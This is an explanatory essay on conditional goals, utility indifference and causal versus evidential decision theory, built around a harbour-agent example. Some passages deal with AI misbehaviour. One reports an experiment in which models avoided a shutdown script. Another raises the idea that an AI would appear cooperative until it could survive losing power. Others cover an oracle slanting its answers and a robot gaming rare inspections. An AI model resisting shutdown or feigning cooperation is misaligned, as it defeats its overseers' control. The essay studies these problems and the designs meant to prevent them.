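# Counterfactual reasoning and conditional goals in agents that act on false beliefs

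## What a conditional goal is and why it can look like a false belief

A conditional goal gives outcomes value only if a stated event happens. For example, someone may want a good seat if a concert goes ahead but have no preference about the seating if it doesn't. The notion belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, firm or machine) should act given what it believes and wants. Researchers in AI safety took it up because an agent whose goals all depend on one event behaves as if that event were certain, even when it knows the event is very unlikely. An onlooker would conclude that the agent is badly misinformed, even though it may have no false beliefs.

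### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose without knowing how things will turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a decision in terms of acts, which the agent can perform, states, which lie outside its control and bear on the result, and outcomes, which are what the agent has preferences about in the end. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. Each state has a probability. To score an act, one multiplies the utility of each outcome it could lead to by the probability of the state that would produce it, and adds up the products:

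EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(A in S₁) + P(S₂) × U(A in S₂) + …

Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest score. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 and carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Going without is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take the umbrella.

Utility here can reflect a concern for charity or for one's children, not just self-interest. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of the acts.

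An ordinary agent weighs how likely each outcome is against how good or bad it would be. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who finds a mushroom and is 80% confident that it is edible. A good meal is worth 1, death is worth −100 and going hungry is worth −1. Eating the mushroom has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, far below the −1 for going hungry, even though the most likely result of eating is a good meal. A conditional goal interferes with this weighing because it removes the stakes from one of the possibilities.

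An event is anything that may or may not happen, such as a coin landing heads. It divides the future into two branches, one in which it happens and one in which it does not. A policy is a complete plan of action. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines it as a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns its next action, or the odds of each possible action. The paper calls an event unriggable if no policy of the agent's can change its probability. The textbook places a similar requirement on the states in any decision table, and gives the example of a student who ignores it by drawing up a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying looks better in both columns because it is more fun either way, but the table leaves out the effect of studying on passing.

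### The harbour agent

A machine manages a quay, and its only goal is to unload a particular ship. The ship has a 1% chance of docking, and nothing the machine does can change that. The machine can clear the quay tonight or leave it alone. If the ship docks, a cleared quay is worth 10 overall and an uncleared one is worth 6, because unloading is slower. If the ship does not dock, clearing the quay will have destroyed goods worth 5 to the owner, while leaving it alone loses nothing. The owner cares about both cases, but the machine's goal assigns a value of 0 to every outcome in which the ship does not dock.

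| | Ship docks (1%) | Ship does not dock (99%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: clear the quay | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Agent: leave it alone | 6 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Owner: clear the quay | 10 | −5 | −4.85 |
| Owner: leave it alone | 6 | 0 | 0.06 |

The agent clears the quay because 0.10 is more than 0.06. The owner expects to lose 4.85 from this, but would have expected to gain 0.06 if the agent had left the quay alone.

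The agent correctly puts the chance of the ship docking at 1%, and it uses that figure correctly. But the 1% multiplies the values of both options, so it cannot affect which is larger. The agent is left comparing 10 with 6, just as an agent certain of the ship's arrival would, and it would still clear the quay if the chance were one in a million.

Someone who watches the machine destroy the goods may try to work out what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision theory* gives the standard view that beliefs and desires together determine what an agent does. Many combinations of belief and desire can therefore explain the same act, so the observer has to assume one to infer the other. If he assumes that the machine wants what the owner wants, clearing the quay makes sense only when 10p − 5(1 − p) is greater than 6p, where p is the probability the machine assigns to docking.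 This requires p to be above 5/9, or about 56%. If the goods were worth 500 instead of 5, p would have to be above 99%. Since the machine clears the quay however valuable the goods are, the observer would have to conclude that it is certain of docking.

Betting will not expose the difference either if the agent values the stakes in only one branch. For example, an agent convinced that a coin can only land tails will bet against heads at any odds. An agent with accurate beliefs will do the same if its reward is constant whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet makes no difference to it in that branch. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who give this example, use the term "effective disbelief" for behaving as if an event could never happen while holding accurate beliefs about it. They also prove that the two kinds of agent behave alike in general, for unriggable events. The harbour agent effectively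 disbelieves that the ship will stay away.

Changing the agent's goal distinguishes a conditional goal from a false belief. If the harbour agent is given the owner's utilities, it uses its accurate 1% probability that the ship will come, compares −4.85 for clearing the quay with 0.06 for leaving it alone, and leaves it alone. An agent that was really sure of the ship would still compare 10 with 6, and would clear the quay in the sincere belief that this helped the owner.

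### Acting before the event and acting after it

So far the agent has acted in the evening, before anyone knows whether the ship will come. Suppose a message arrives in the morning that the ship has turned back. What the agent does next is separate from how it prepared.

If the message removed all possibility of docking, every act would score 0 and the agent would have no reason to do anything, good or bad. Its goal would have lapsed, much as the wish for a good seat lapses when the concert is cancelled.

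Messages are rarely that conclusive. The sender may have confused two ships, or the captain may change his mind again. Suppose the agent still gives docking a one-in-a-million chance, and the owner has since put fresh goods on the quay. Clearing them away scores 0.00001 and leaving them scores 0.000006. Clearing still scores higher, as it did the night before, so the agent destroys the new goods too. It will do so again the next day if any chance of docking is left.

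These two faults give the owner different reasons to worry. An agent that prepares for an event that never happens wastes the resources it spends on preparing, but it stops once the event is settled. An agent that keeps acting for the sake of that event after learning that it didn't happen has no natural stopping point. This also looks far less like ordinary bad judgement. Many sensible people prepare for things that have a 1% chance of happening, but a harbourmaster who kept destroying cargo for a ship that everyone knew had gone home would be fired. A design can have the first fault without the second, as the earliest proposal of this kind did.

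### Utility indifference

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The report opens with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against its makers. A clever enough AI would first disable the detonator or stop the person, but Armstrong wanted it to ignore both.

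His method leaves the machine's beliefs alone and adjusts its utilities. Let some chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the explosives go off. Take the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, and divide them into those with an explosion and those without. Let U₁ be the average utility of the explosion worlds, weighted by probability, and U₀ that of the others. Every explosion world then has its utility u replaced by

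v = u − U₁ + U₀

and the remaining worlds keep the utility they had. The two averages are now equal, so before the measurement the machine has nothing to gain or lose from a change in the odds of an explosion. It plans as though the explosives will not go off.

The worlds must share a history because an earlier version without that requirement failed. Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* recounts that he first thought of adjusting all the explosion worlds by a single amount, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two without an explosion, worth 2 and 0, and two with one, worth 0 each. The averages are 1 and 0, so the adjustment adds 1 to both explosion worlds. If the machine then learns something that rules out the worthless no-explosion world and one of the explosion worlds, it compares 2 with 1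 and cares about the detonator again. This cannot happen among worlds with the same history up to the measurement, because nothing the machine learns before the measurement can rule out some of them and keep the rest.

Applied to the harbour, the method produces a different agent from the one in the table. The method keeps the owner's utilities for the docking branch and raises those for the no-ship branch to match. If the quay is cleared and no ship comes, the value rises by 15, from −5 to 10. If the quay is not cleared and no ship comes, it rises by 6, from 0 to 6. Clearing then scores 10 and leaving scores 6 at any probability of docking, so this agent also destroys the goods. It behaves better in the morning if no ship has come, because it then stops acting for the docking branch. It keeps the bonus of 15 whether it protects the owner's remaining property or lets it rot, so the owner's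 ordinary preferences decide between those again. The agent in the table has no such preferences to return to, because it gives every outcome in the no-ship branch the same value.

Part of the appeal was that a designer could apply the adjustment without understanding what the machine's goal would lead to. One reader of the forum post objected that a real AI's utilities would be spread through its whole workings, so there would be no separate piece of code to filter. Another accepted the scheme but doubted that it would help much, because a machine that ignored the explosives would still know that people could cut its power, and would go on appearing cooperative until it could survive losing power as well. Armstrong granted that the difference might be small, and thought that the explosives were not the best use of the idea.

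The off switch is still the usual motive for this work, although how strong a reason it provides is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs further assumptions and much more evidence. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models avoided a shutdown script between 88% and 95% of the time. He points out that the task involved no significant harm, and that researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. He also warns that technical fixes for the shutdown problem tend to make agents perform worse.

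In the discussion under his post, Armstrong also suggested using indifference for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might choose its answers for their effect on the reader. Armstrong suggested passing each answer through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone reads it, and making the oracle indifferent to whether that happens. The oracle would then answer as if nobody were going to read the answer, even though people nearly always would.

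A rare inspection can be used in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves at the bar. It gains 1 for each drink served to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for each drink served to anyone else and each time it asks for identification. A human checks one attendee in a hundred at random, corrects any wrong decision about a wristband and deducts 1 for it. Under these rewards the robot gives everybody a wristband, which earns it an average of 0.99 per attendee, against about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. If its rewards count only for the attendees whom the human checks, it behaves as if everyone were checked, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. This benefits the venue, which wants the robot to treat the other ninety-nine attendees as it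 would treat the one who is checked. At the harbour, behaving as suits the ship's arrival destroys the owner's goods in the other ninety-nine cases.

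## What stays fixed when an event is supposed

The harbour agent clears the quay as though the ship were certain to dock. But when an agent supposes that the ship docks, it also has to suppose something about why.

Say that the ship docks only in good weather, which occurs on half of all days. It docks on one good day in fifty, when its captain prefers this port to the next one up the coast, so the overall chance of docking is still 1%. Unloading is worth 10 in good weather and 2 in bad weather, when the wind keeps stopping the crane. If the agent supposes that the ship docks, the value of unloading can be 10, 6 or 2, depending on what the agent holds fixed.

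### Learning that the ship has docked

An agent conditions on an event when it treats the event as something it has learned. It throws out every possibility in which the event doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The conditional probability of S given A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

and the conditional expectation of a value V is its average over the possibilities that remain:

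E(V | A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A)

*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) sets out the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory in terms of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the expected utility given that the proposition is true.

The ship docks only in good weather, so P(good weather | docks) = 1 and the conditional expectation is 10. Conditioning preserves the relative odds of the remaining possibilities. Everything else may change, including the agent's beliefs about what caused the event. Here the probability of good weather rises from 1/2 to 1 because the docking is evidence of good weather, even though it doesn't affect the weather.

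A conditional goal makes an agent reason in this way whether or not its designer intended it. Only the docking branch counts for the harbour agent, so its expected utility is P(docks) × E(V | docks), and it acts as if it were sure that the ship will dock and the sun will shine. If it is offered storm gear that costs 1 and raises the value of unloading in bad weather from 2 to 8, it will refuse, because unloading in sunshine is worth 10 without the gear and 9 with it. Refusing is sensible here, since the ship never comes in bad weather and the agent would never use the gear.

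### Making the ship dock

Now suppose a tug could bring the ship in on any day for a fee of 7. An owner who looked through his records would find that unloading had been worth 10 every time, and might hire the tug expecting to gain 3. But he would lose 1 on average, because the tug brings the ship in on bad days as well as good ones.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes two probabilities. P(E | A) is the probability of E given that A happens, and P(E | do(A)) is the probability of E given that something makes A happen, so that A no longer depends on its usual causes. In Vassend's example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, so P(cancer | smoking) is higher than P(cancer | not smoking). But taking up smoking for pleasure doesn't change a person's genes or his risk of cancer.

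Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, give the machinery, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model has two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model settle the exogenous variables, and a full list of their values is a context. Equations settle the endogenous variables. At the harbour the context consists of the weather and the captain's preference, and there are two equations:

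- The ship docks if the weather is good and the captain prefers this port.
- The value is 10 if the ship docks in good weather, 2 if it docks in bad weather, and 0 if it does not dock.

The intervention do(docks) replaces the first equation with "the ship docks" and leaves the second alone. It also leaves alone the probabilities of the contexts. The expected value is then

E(V | do(docks)) = Σ P(u) × V(u after the replacement)

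where u runs over the contexts. Half of the probability still lies on good weather, so the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. An intervention keeps the probabilities of an event's causes, together with every equation except the one it replaces, and lets the event's effects vary. An agent that supposed the docking in this way would buy the storm gear, which raises its expected value from 6 to 8. It would be preparing for a ship in a storm, and without a tug that combination never occurs.

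Evidence about ordinary days often suffices to work out the result of an intervention. Vassend describes how defenders of conditioning hold fixed whatever lies behind a misleading correlation. Among people who have the gene, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, so conditioning on the gene as well as on smoking removes the illusion. The same trick at the harbour would take the expected value given docking in each kind of weather and average over the weather:

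0.5 × E(V | docks, good) + 0.5 × E(V | docks, bad)

But the last term is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by the probability of a docking in bad weather, which is 0. The figure of 2 has to come from knowing how cranes behave in wind, since no number of harbour records would supply it.

If a coin toss unrelated to the weather decided whether the ship docked, the agent would learn nothing about the weather from the docking. Conditioning would then give 6, just as intervention does. Armstrong's use of a quantum measurement to set off the explosives has the same advantage, since such an event has no earlier causes for the machine to draw conclusions about.

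### Had the ship docked

By evening the agent knows that the day was bad and that no ship came. It can still ask what unloading would have been worth if the ship had docked. This is a counterfactual question, and Pearl's method answers it in three steps. The agent infers the background from what it has observed, changes the variable, and recomputes everything that depends on it. Here the background is bad weather. The captain's preference remains unknown, because on a bad day the ship stays away whatever he prefers. The agent then replaces the docking equation with "the ship docks", and the value equation returns 2. In symbols,

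E(V_docks | bad weather, no ship) = 2

where V_docks is the value that V takes after the replacement. The evidence on the right of the bar is about the actual day, while V_docks belongs to a day that never happened.

The difference between this answer and the 6 from a plain intervention depends on how much the agent knows. If the agent had noticed that no ship came but had not looked at the sky, the ship's absence would be very slight evidence against good weather. The probability of good weather would fall to 0.49/0.99, or about 49.5%, and the counterfactual value would be about 5.96.

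| Supposition | Held fixed | May vary | Value of unloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on docking | Relative odds of the worlds in which the ship docks | Beliefs about causes and effects | 10 |
| Intervention, do(docks) | Probabilities of the causes; all other equations | The docking and its effects | 6 |
| Counterfactual, on a day known to be bad | The background inferred from what happened | The docking and its effects | 2 |

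Counterfactual reasoning requires more knowledge than predicting the effects of interventions, and experiments cannot always provide it. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, write Y(d) for the outcome a person would have under decision d, and note that nobody ever observes more than one of these outcomes for the same person. In one of their examples, a judge can release arrestees or impose cash bail. Five-sixths of the arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and six-sevenths would avoid it under bail, so bail does better on average by 1/42. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 1/7 of the arrestees and causes one for 5/42. But the averages would be the same if bail prevented a rearrest for 1/42 and caused none. Even a perfect experiment on bail would give the judge only the two averages, so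 he could not tell which of these cases was true.

### The closest world

Philosophers had a theory of counterfactuals before Pearl did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) introduces the subject with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. To judge the first sentence, we keep the fact that Kennedy was killed and revise our belief about who killed him, much as in conditioning. For the second, we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot and consider how events would have gone from there.

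When we suppose something contrary to fact, it is hard to say which other facts stay fixed. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen in the room and that the match was dry. They cannot hold fixed every actual fact apart from the striking, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Adding a detail to the supposition can also change the outcome. If I had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit. So the original sentence can be true even if the match fails to light in some possible worlds where somebody strikes it.

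Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, working separately around 1970, proposed that "If A were the case, C would be the case", written A > C, is true if C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. Every world is closer to itself than any other world is, a condition philosophers call centering, so if A is true, the closest world where A holds is the actual one. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest, while Stalnaker required exactly one.

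Kit Fine showed in 1975 that the "closest" world cannot simply be the one most similar to ours overall. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a fuse blows resembles our peaceful world far more than one in ruins does. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by maximizing the stretch of history that matches ours perfectly, and then by avoiding small, local violations. Approximate resemblance in particular facts matters little or not at all. The blown fuse requires an extra violation of law and adds only approximate resemblance, so the world with the war is closer.

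On the bad day at the harbour, Lewis's ranking gives the same answer as Pearl's method. A world can match ours exactly until shortly before the docking, then diverge in some small way that brings the captain into port while the weather stays bad. For the weather to be good, history would have to diverge days earlier, or a storm would have to vanish suddenly, which would be a large violation of the laws of nature. Halpern and Piermont report a general result behind this agreement: causal models without causal loops correspond exactly to a subclass of closest-world models.

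Ordinary speakers do not always follow Lewis. A harbourmaster might say, "If the ship had docked today, the weather would have had to be good, so unloading would have gone well." He is backtracking, which means reasoning from the supposed event to its causes and changing them to fit. This reading gives 10 even on a day that he knows was bad. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives an everyday example. Someone obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep can truly say that if he had got up at 6 instead of 8, he would have gone to bed at 10. The paper still allows that a decision theorist may stipulate which kind of conditional his theory uses.

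The backtracking answer has the same value as the conditional expectation but is reached differently. An agent that has already ruled out good weather cannot condition on the ship's docking, because it now gives docking a probability of 0. (If it keeps some tiny doubt, conditioning will work on that doubt, which matters once the event has failed to happen.) To get 10 on the bad day, the agent has to forget what it knows about the weather. Ernest Adams proposed something close to this when he tied the assertability of A > C to the probability the speaker gave C, conditional on A, before learning that A was false. A harbourmaster who learns from the morning forecast of the bad weather, and so of the ship's absence, would have to use the conditional expectation from the night before, which was 10. Some later theories use objective chances shortly before the matter was settled. By then the storm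 is already blowing, so these theories avoid Adams's answer, though they need a definition of "shortly".

### A chosen value, an actual value and the usual odds

"Holding the weather fixed" can mean several things, and an argument can easily go wrong if it switches from one meaning to another. Suppose the weather can change at midday, and a bad morning has a one in four chance of being followed by a good afternoon. The crew always unload in the afternoon. This morning was bad, the ship stayed away, and the afternoon was good.

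If the ship had docked this morning, the value an agent assigns to unloading would depend on how it treats the afternoon's weather. If it keeps the actual weather, which was good, the value is 10. If it uses the odds as they stood at breakfast, the value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. An agent testing whether its crane could cope may instead set the weather to bad, whatever really happened, which gives a value of 2.

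Many people find it natural to keep the actual value here. In an example credited to Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on heads and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds plainly true, even though the coin fell after you declined and could have fallen otherwise. This is awkward for Lewis's ranking, which gives little or no weight to particular facts such as how the coin landed. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases.

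Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that when we suppose a change, we hold fixed the facts it does not causally affect, whether they lie in the past or the future. He uses a lottery as an example. You refuse to buy ticket 17, and 17 wins a chance draw. If you had bought it, you would have won, because your purchase would not have affected the draw. But if the company had used a different, identical machine, 17 might or might not have won, because the choice of machine is one of the causes of the result. By Kment's rule, the harbour's fine afternoon stays fine, because ships don't affect the weather.

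An intervention on the docking, considered the night before, combines two of these senses. It sets the docking to a chosen value and leaves the weather with its usual odds. A counterfactual considered afterwards also sets the docking to a chosen value, but keeps the weather at its actual value if the agent knows it. Conditioning makes the ship certain to dock without setting the docking, and the odds of the weather change as a result.

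### Two kinds of expected utility

The choice among suppositions matters most when the supposed event is the agent's own act. The expected utility formula in the previous section weighted each outcome by P(S), the unconditional probability of a state, and gave the wrong result for the student whose studying affects whether she passes. Jeffrey's theory, known as evidential decision theory, replaces P(S) with P(S | A), the probability of the state given the act. On this theory, the student should study, since P(pass | study) is high.

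It also tells people to avoid acts that are merely bad signs. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, gives the example of seeing a therapist. People who see therapists are more likely than others to suffer from anxiety, but staying at home is no cure for it. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, held that a rational person asks of each act what would happen if he performed it. Their formula for an act A is

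U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × V(S and A)

where the sum runs over the states S. This is the classic form of causal decision theory. Since seeing a therapist does not cause anxiety, the probability of "if I saw a therapist, I would be anxious" is no higher than the probability of being anxious anyway.

Newcomb's problem is the standard test of the two theories. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Kment calculates that with a 99% reliable predictor, taking one box is worth $990,000 under evidential decision theory and taking both is worth $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the contents of the opaque box are already settled, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever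 the player thinks the opaque box contains.

### The collapse

Gibbard and Harper also proved a result that is less convenient for their own position. It assumes two principles. Modus ponens says that if A and A > S are both true, then S is true. Conditional excluded middle says that for any A and S, either A > S or A > not-S is true. The second principle holds if there is always a single closest world, as in Stalnaker's theory.

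Take any world in which A is true. If A > S holds there, so does S, by modus ponens. Conversely, suppose that S holds there. If A > S were false, conditional excluded middle would make A > not-S true, and modus ponens would then make S false, which contradicts the assumption. So wherever A is true, A > S and S are true or false together, and one can swap them:

P(A > S | A) = P((A > S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A)

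The probability of a counterfactual, given its antecedent, collapses to an ordinary conditional probability.

In the harbour example, "If the ship docked, unloading would be worth 10" is true on good days and false on bad ones, so its probability is 1/2, and the expected value is 6. But given that the ship actually docks, the day must be good, so the counterfactual has probability 1 and the expected value is 10, the same as conditioning gave. This happens because, in the worlds where the ship docks, what would happen if it docked is what does happen. If the agent counts only those worlds, a designer who dislikes conditioning therefore can't avoid it by writing the agent's goal in counterfactual terms.

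### Egan's objection

The collapse became important to causal decision theory because of Andy Egan's 2007 objection. Egan takes causal decision theorists to hold fixed an agent's initial views about the causal structure of the world. He thinks this is a mistake when the agent will learn something about that structure from the act itself. In his example *Murder Lesion*, as Fusco retells it, Mary is considering whether to shoot a dictator, and wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion causes murderous tendencies and spoils the aim. Mary thinks she probably has good aim and probably won't shoot.

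Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and holding fire 0. Mary is 90% confident that she would hit if she shot, given that she holds fire, but only 10% confident given that she shoots, since shooting is a sign of the lesion. She gives herself a 5% chance of shooting. Her overall confidence that she would hit is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so under causal decision theory shooting scores 0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 10 = 7.2, and she should shoot. That looks reckless, because she will expect to miss when she pulls the trigger. Egan would have her use the confidence she will have once she has decided to shoot, P(shoot > hit | shoot), which is 0.1 and gives shooting a score of −8.

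Although the proposal seems to keep the causal counterfactuals and add only that people learn from what they do, it replaces P(A > S) with P(A > S | A), which collapses to P(S | A). This turns Gibbard and Harper's formula back into Jeffrey's. Egan's agent then becomes an evidential one and takes a single box in Newcomb's problem, but Egan agrees with causal decision theorists that one should take both. Fusco observes that it is therefore unclear how Egan could formalise a theory that gives the answers he wants in both cases.

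Conditional excluded middle is doubtful, but rejecting it doesn't prevent the collapse. If nobody flips a fair coin, it seems arbitrary that one of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" should be true and the other false. Lewis called this objection decisive and rewrote the formula so that an act leads to a chance of each state. For example, if I flipped the coin, its chance of landing heads would be one half. Fusco proves that the collapse happens again with Lewis's formula, assuming only that if an act would bring about one set of chances, it wouldn't bring about another. Even the original proof works with centering alone.

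Fusco considers two replies that a causal decision theorist could make. The first is to accept the collapse and conclude that Egan's argument from future beliefs just restates the old evidential argument, which causal decision theorists had already learned to resist in Newcomb's problem. Fusco prefers the second, though she only sketches it. Egan assumes that people update their confidence in counterfactuals by conditioning, as they do with ordinary facts, but some sentences do not work that way. For example, someone who learns that it might rain should give rain a probability above 0, but conditioning on "it might rain" as an ordinary fact cannot guarantee this. If counterfactuals about chances behave in the same way, one of the premises of Egan's argument is false.

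Other defences rely on Mary's ability to notice which way she is leaning. As she inclines towards shooting, she gains evidence that she has the lesion, and her confidence in her aim drops. With the figures above, shooting scores 7.2 when she gives it a 5% chance, but 0 when she gives it 50%. She is never both nearly sure that she will shoot and in favour of shooting. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* examines decisions that shift in this way as the agent deliberates, and argues for a "Simple Response" on which *Murder Lesion* is no counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary is then no longer reckless, but she is left undecided, which will not satisfy people who find it obvious that she should hold fire. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases.

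*Egan and Agents* tries to rescue evidential decision theory instead. It proposes testing whether a correlation is misleading by finding a feature that matters to the agent and is correlated with the act but causally independent of it, then holding that feature fixed as a hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem, the feature is the contents of the opaque box. Taking both boxes pays more whether one supposes the box full or empty, so the correlation is misleading. If Mary supposes first that she has the lesion and then that she lacks it, she gets opposite answers about whether to shoot, so the correlation between shooting and missing is still relevant to her decision.

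### The past and the laws of nature

If the captain's rule against docking in bad weather never fails, someone who imagines a docking on the bad day has to change either the rule or the weather. Unloading is worth 2 if he keeps the weather and lets the captain break the rule, and 10 if he keeps the rule and changes the weather.

According to determinism, yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together settle what everyone does today. An agent who compares two acts is therefore comparing at least one that the past and the laws rule out. On Lewis's account, the agent supposes such an act by holding the past fixed and allowing a small violation of the laws, just as an intervention on a causal model holds the context fixed and overrides one equation.

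Arif Ahmed devised bets that turn this into a practical problem. In the version that Kment discusses, you are certain of determinism and are deciding whether to raise your arm. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together necessitate that you do not raise it. The payoffs are these:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
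| Do not raise it | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing you do can affect the past or the laws of nature, so causal decision theory gives P the same probability, p, whether you raise your arm or keep it down. Raising it has an expected payoff of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and keeping it down has an expected payoff of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars. Raising it is therefore better by $9 whatever p is. But if determinism is true, P is true exactly when you keep your arm down, so you are certain to lose $1 by raising it and certain to gain $1 by keeping it down. The calculation is wrong because it gives weight to the $10 prize, which you could win only by doing something that the past and the laws had made impossible. Evidential decision theory gets the case right, and Ahmed counts this in its favour.

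A causal decision theorist could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Some philosophers favour that account of counterfactuals, and it solves this bet, but Kment replies with another. Its payoffs depend on whether the laws and the world's state yesterday, as it in fact was, together necessitate that you keep your arm down. The words "in fact" mean that the proposition is about yesterday's actual state, even when one imagines a world with a different past. Since the laws are also held fixed, the proposition again has the same probability under both acts, and raising your arm again comes out better, although it is certain to lose.

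Kment's own proposal is that an agent should never suppose away a fact that it knows its decision cannot affect. The past and the laws both belong to these facts, so it must hold both of them fixed. To make this possible, it should assess each act on the assumption that the past and the laws leave room for it. An agent that is certain that they settle its choice, one way or the other, then ends up with the same utilities as in evidential decision theory. An agent that is certain that they leave the choice open gets those of causal decision theory. If it is unsure, the utility of an act A is a weighted average:

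U(A) = P(settled | A is possible) × EU_evidential(A | settled) + P(open | A is possible) × EU_causal(A | open)

"Settled" means that the facts the agent can't influence determine whether it does A, and "possible" means that those facts are compatible with the agent doing A.

The proposal handles Ahmed's bets, but it changes the verdict on some versions of Newcomb's problem. It implies that a player who is certain that the past and the laws settle her choice should take one box. Most causal decision theorists will object that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. Kment has to reject that argument as a general principle and offers a restricted version instead.

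Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory without such a concession, in reply to Adam Elga's formal proof against the theory. Her defence stresses that laws of nature act as predictors. A law that entails what you will do resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theorists never thought that a predictor's reliability was a reason to take one box. The analogy is weakest in Ahmed's bet. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can make a mistake, so a player who takes both boxes may win $1,001,000, whereas no one who accepts determinism thinks the $10 in Ahmed's bet has ever been won.

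## How changing a goal imitates changing a belief

The harbour agent's goal makes it act as if the ship were certain to dock. A goal can imitate less extreme beliefs too. Suppose the owner wants a machine to act as if the ship had a 50% chance of arriving, when the real chance is 1%. He could try to give it that false belief. *Utility vs Probability*, a forum post in which Armstrong draws together his earlier proposals, shows that changing the machine's goal instead produces the same behaviour and leaves its beliefs accurate.

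### Multiplying the utilities in one branch

Let X be an event that the agent cannot affect, and let A and B be two acts. Write d₁ for how much better A is than B if X happens, and d₀ for how much better it is if X does not happen. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = P(X) × d₁ + P(not X) × d₀

The odds of X are P(X) divided by P(not X), so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. To multiply the odds by k, one multiplies P(X) by k, leaves P(not X) alone, and divides both by their new sum, N = k × P(X) + P(not X), so that they add up to 1 again. The difference between the acts becomes

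[k × P(X) × d₁ + P(not X) × d₀] / N

Now go back to the original probabilities and multiply every utility in the X branch by k instead. Every difference in that branch also grows by a factor of k, which gives

k × P(X) × d₁ + P(not X) × d₀

The two results differ only in that one is divided by N. Since N is positive and the same for all acts, both agents prefer the same act. One reader of the post suspected that the method would fail with more than two acts. Armstrong replied that it works for any number, because the definition of the new utilities doesn't refer to the acts.

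Suppose a machine at the harbour has the owner's utilities. Clearing the quay is better than leaving it alone by 4 if the ship docks, and worse by 5 if it doesn't. At even odds, clearing scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 relative to leaving. If the machine keeps its 1% and the designer multiplies the utilities in the docking branch by 99, clearing scores 0.01 × 99 × 4 − 0.99 × 5 = −0.99, and dividing by N = 1.98 gives −0.5 again. The machine leaves the quay alone in both cases, because an agent with the owner's utilities clears it only if it puts the chance of docking above 5/9. To make the machine clear the quay, the designer would need a multiplier above 123.75.

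No multiplier, however large, makes the machine act as though it were certain. To achieve that, the designer has to multiply the utilities in the other branch by 0, which makes every outcome there worth the same. This turns the owner's utilities into the conditional goal that the harbour agent had from the start.

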